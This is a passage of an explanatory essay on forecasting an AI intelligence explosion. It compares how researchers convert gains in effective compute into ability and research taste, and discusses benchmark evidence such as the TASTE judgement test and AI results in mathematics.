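Greenblatt's brain estimate starts from the finding that people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12%) larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold larger brain would be 20 such steps, which gives a gain of six standard deviations. He gives this estimate less weight than the evidence from AI systems, but it pulls his overall estimate up. If the true figure were 3 standard deviations per tenfold gain, a millionfold gain would add 18, far more than the differences between people could help us imagine.

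Returns could also fall off beyond the human range. The best AI researchers get much more out of the same compute than the median researcher, so Greenblatt sees no sign of diminishing returns among people. But six standard deviations is more than the distance from the median to the best of two million people, and he thinks returns could drop steeply slightly above the best humans.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones in standard deviations. It imagines drawing people endlessly from the process that produced a company's researchers, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the share of them that an AI system would beat. It converts that share into a number of standard deviations from the median, and uses this scale to measure the two-step lead that defines a superintelligent AI researcher.

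The project defines general superintelligence by comparing an AI system with the median taker of American college entrance tests, supposing that all the test-takers had trained for the job. Otherwise the standard would depend on how large and selective each profession is. Forethought's example has this problem, since its answer changes with the rank of a company's median employee.

The project translates these distances into research taste. Its model assumes that someone at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. If that person is the company's best, and every further step of the same size multiplies taste by 3.7 again, a superintelligent researcher would learn about 14 times as much from each experiment as the best person. The model lowers this multiple as taste approaches a limit. The project considers taste a more natural unit than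 Forethought's number of extra workers, and using it avoids estimating how many ordinary researchers equal one superhuman researcher. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for researchers so much better than the people it is based on.

### Past progress as a yardstick

Forethought also compares an explosion with the recent history of AI. About three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and about three more before o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. A thousandfold gain corresponds to one of these steps and a millionfold gain to both. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs but rarely kept to a point, while o3 could compete with strong human programmers. An explosion would start from systems that already match expert researchers, so its steps might look quite different.

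Mathematics is a more recent example of progress over three years, though few other fields have advanced as far in that time. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

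Greenblatt suggests extrapolating from the period just before full automation. Suppose AI systems took two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If the next year brought five years of progress, AI systems would advance 2.5 times as far. On his rough figures, the median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field and the best few researchers are 4.5 above it. The first advance is therefore 3 standard deviations and the second is 7.5, close to the 7.2 from his other method.

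This calculation has to allow for the help AI systems were already giving. If they crossed the first gap in one calendar year, at three times the ordinary pace, that gap was equivalent to three years of ordinary progress. Five more years of ordinary progress would then cover only 1.7 gaps. The method needs no conversion from effective compute, but forecasters can use it only once AI systems have nearly crossed the first gap.

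### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Counting better judgement as extra copies assumes that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one, which Tadepalli disputes. His central values show how differently extra AI labour and greater ability affect research before full automation:

| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | Share of tasks that only people can do | Research output, compared with people alone |
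|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | About 200 times |
| 1 million | 10% | About 360 times |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 950 times |

A thousand times as much AI labour less than doubles the company's research output, because people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. Making AI capable enough to do nine tenths of the remaining human work raises output almost fivefold.

Full automation removes the tasks that only people can do, but the objection could still apply in another form if some discoveries need a researcher of a certain ability. A million copies of an average researcher might never make them. A large gain in effective compute would then be worth much less if it came mostly from models needing less compute to run, as it does when developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Forethought's simulation would treat such a gain as if it had also improved judgement, because it represents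 ability as a single number.

Davidson expects most of the gain to come as greater ability. If so, and if Tadepalli is right that no number of average researchers could do what one far better researcher does, counting the gain in copies would understate it. Ord similarly treats models based on efficiency alone, which he says describe a "labour explosion", as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent at every stage. The objection is therefore stronger against how forecasters add up the gains than against the size of the gains.

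### Measures that grow while ability levels off

A thousandfold gain on one scale can be tiny on another. Ord illustrates this with the average time a system works before making a mistake. Suppose mistakes happen at random, and a system makes one every hour on average. It completes an hour-long task without a mistake 37% of the time. If the average time rises a thousandfold, the system succeeds 99.9% of the time. Another thousandfold gain adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the success rate.

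METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes half the time, behaves similarly. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, but only for the kinds of computer task in METR's test. The system could still lack skills the test leaves out, such as creativity, learning continually from experience, or learning from few examples. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less compute.

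Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would make today's AI designs good at everything. Much recent progress came from training in which a computer can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Where no such check exists, he thinks performance may plateau. If so, a company could achieve the forecast millionfold gain in effective compute and still not have AI systems that surpass people in every area.

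The choice of scale also affects whether progress seems to speed up. In chess, a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, and Ord notes that a researcher could describe this record as either linear or exponential progress. There is little agreement on which scale is more natural. Forethought's "three times as far" also depends on the scale. It holds for the logarithm of rank, but the ratio is somewhat different in standard deviations and completely different in research output.

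Kokotajlo, in his comments on the AI Futures Project's model, accepts that current methods are plausibly weak at continual learning and at learning from little data, and he doesn't know how close AI systems are to the human level in either skill. But he isn't sure that AI research needs these skills, because AI systems can pool the experience of many copies, manage large files of notes and retrain often. He also expects that once research accelerates dramatically, it will soon produce new methods that supply the missing skills. His reply works only if systems without those skills can discover how to provide them, and can do so without relying on judgement that is hard to check.

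### Gains where answers can be checked

The mathematics results of 2026 are the clearest sign so far of how uneven AI ability can be. AI systems have produced hundreds of results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades. Patel sees this as a preview of AI research, but agrees that progress has favoured parts of mathematics that are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples, over building new theories. No single scale of ability can describe a system that solves a Millennium Prize problem but shows little sign of asking important new questions.

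Choosing what to work on seems to lag far behind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI systems can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI system, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers preferred the same proposal 77% of the time. The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%, and only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, narrowly did better than guessing.

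In METR's pilot, participants worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with an older model on a programming task with an easily measured result. The contrast with Fable 5's score on the judgement test is suggestive, but the test has only 92 pairs, and its correct answers are the ones experienced researchers preferred, which might not be the research that would have turned out best. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when they let it think for longer, so more compute may provide some of this judgement. Most other models did not improve consistently.

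The conversions above may not hold equally for all abilities, because their evidence comes mainly from exams, contests and Go, where anyone can check the answers. Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude may not apply to judgement that takes years to prove right. If such judgement improves at a sixth of that rate, the ratio ronbodkin assumes for research taste that is hard to check, a millionfold gain would add 1.2 standard deviations. AI systems would then go from slightly below the best human researchers to slightly above them in choosing what to study, while pulling more than six standard deviations ahead in programming.

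An AI system that can do all AI research must choose its own projects about as well as a company's researchers do, so the weakness that *TASTE* measures would have to disappear before the explosion begins. This requirement delays the start but doesn't determine how quickly judgement improves afterwards.

Patel replies that AI companies mainly need training methods that work. If he is right, effective compute could grow as fast as forecast even if AI systems stayed weak at choosing deep questions. But his argument gives less reason to expect equal gains in other fields, especially those where the choice of question matters most.

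Greenblatt expects AI systems to be far better than people at some parts of a job by the time they match top experts at the whole of it. He adds that a system usually has many ways to reach a goal, so a weakness in one field might not limit it much. For example, a system that cannot judge which of two research programmes is more promising could run both if the company has enough compute for the experiments.
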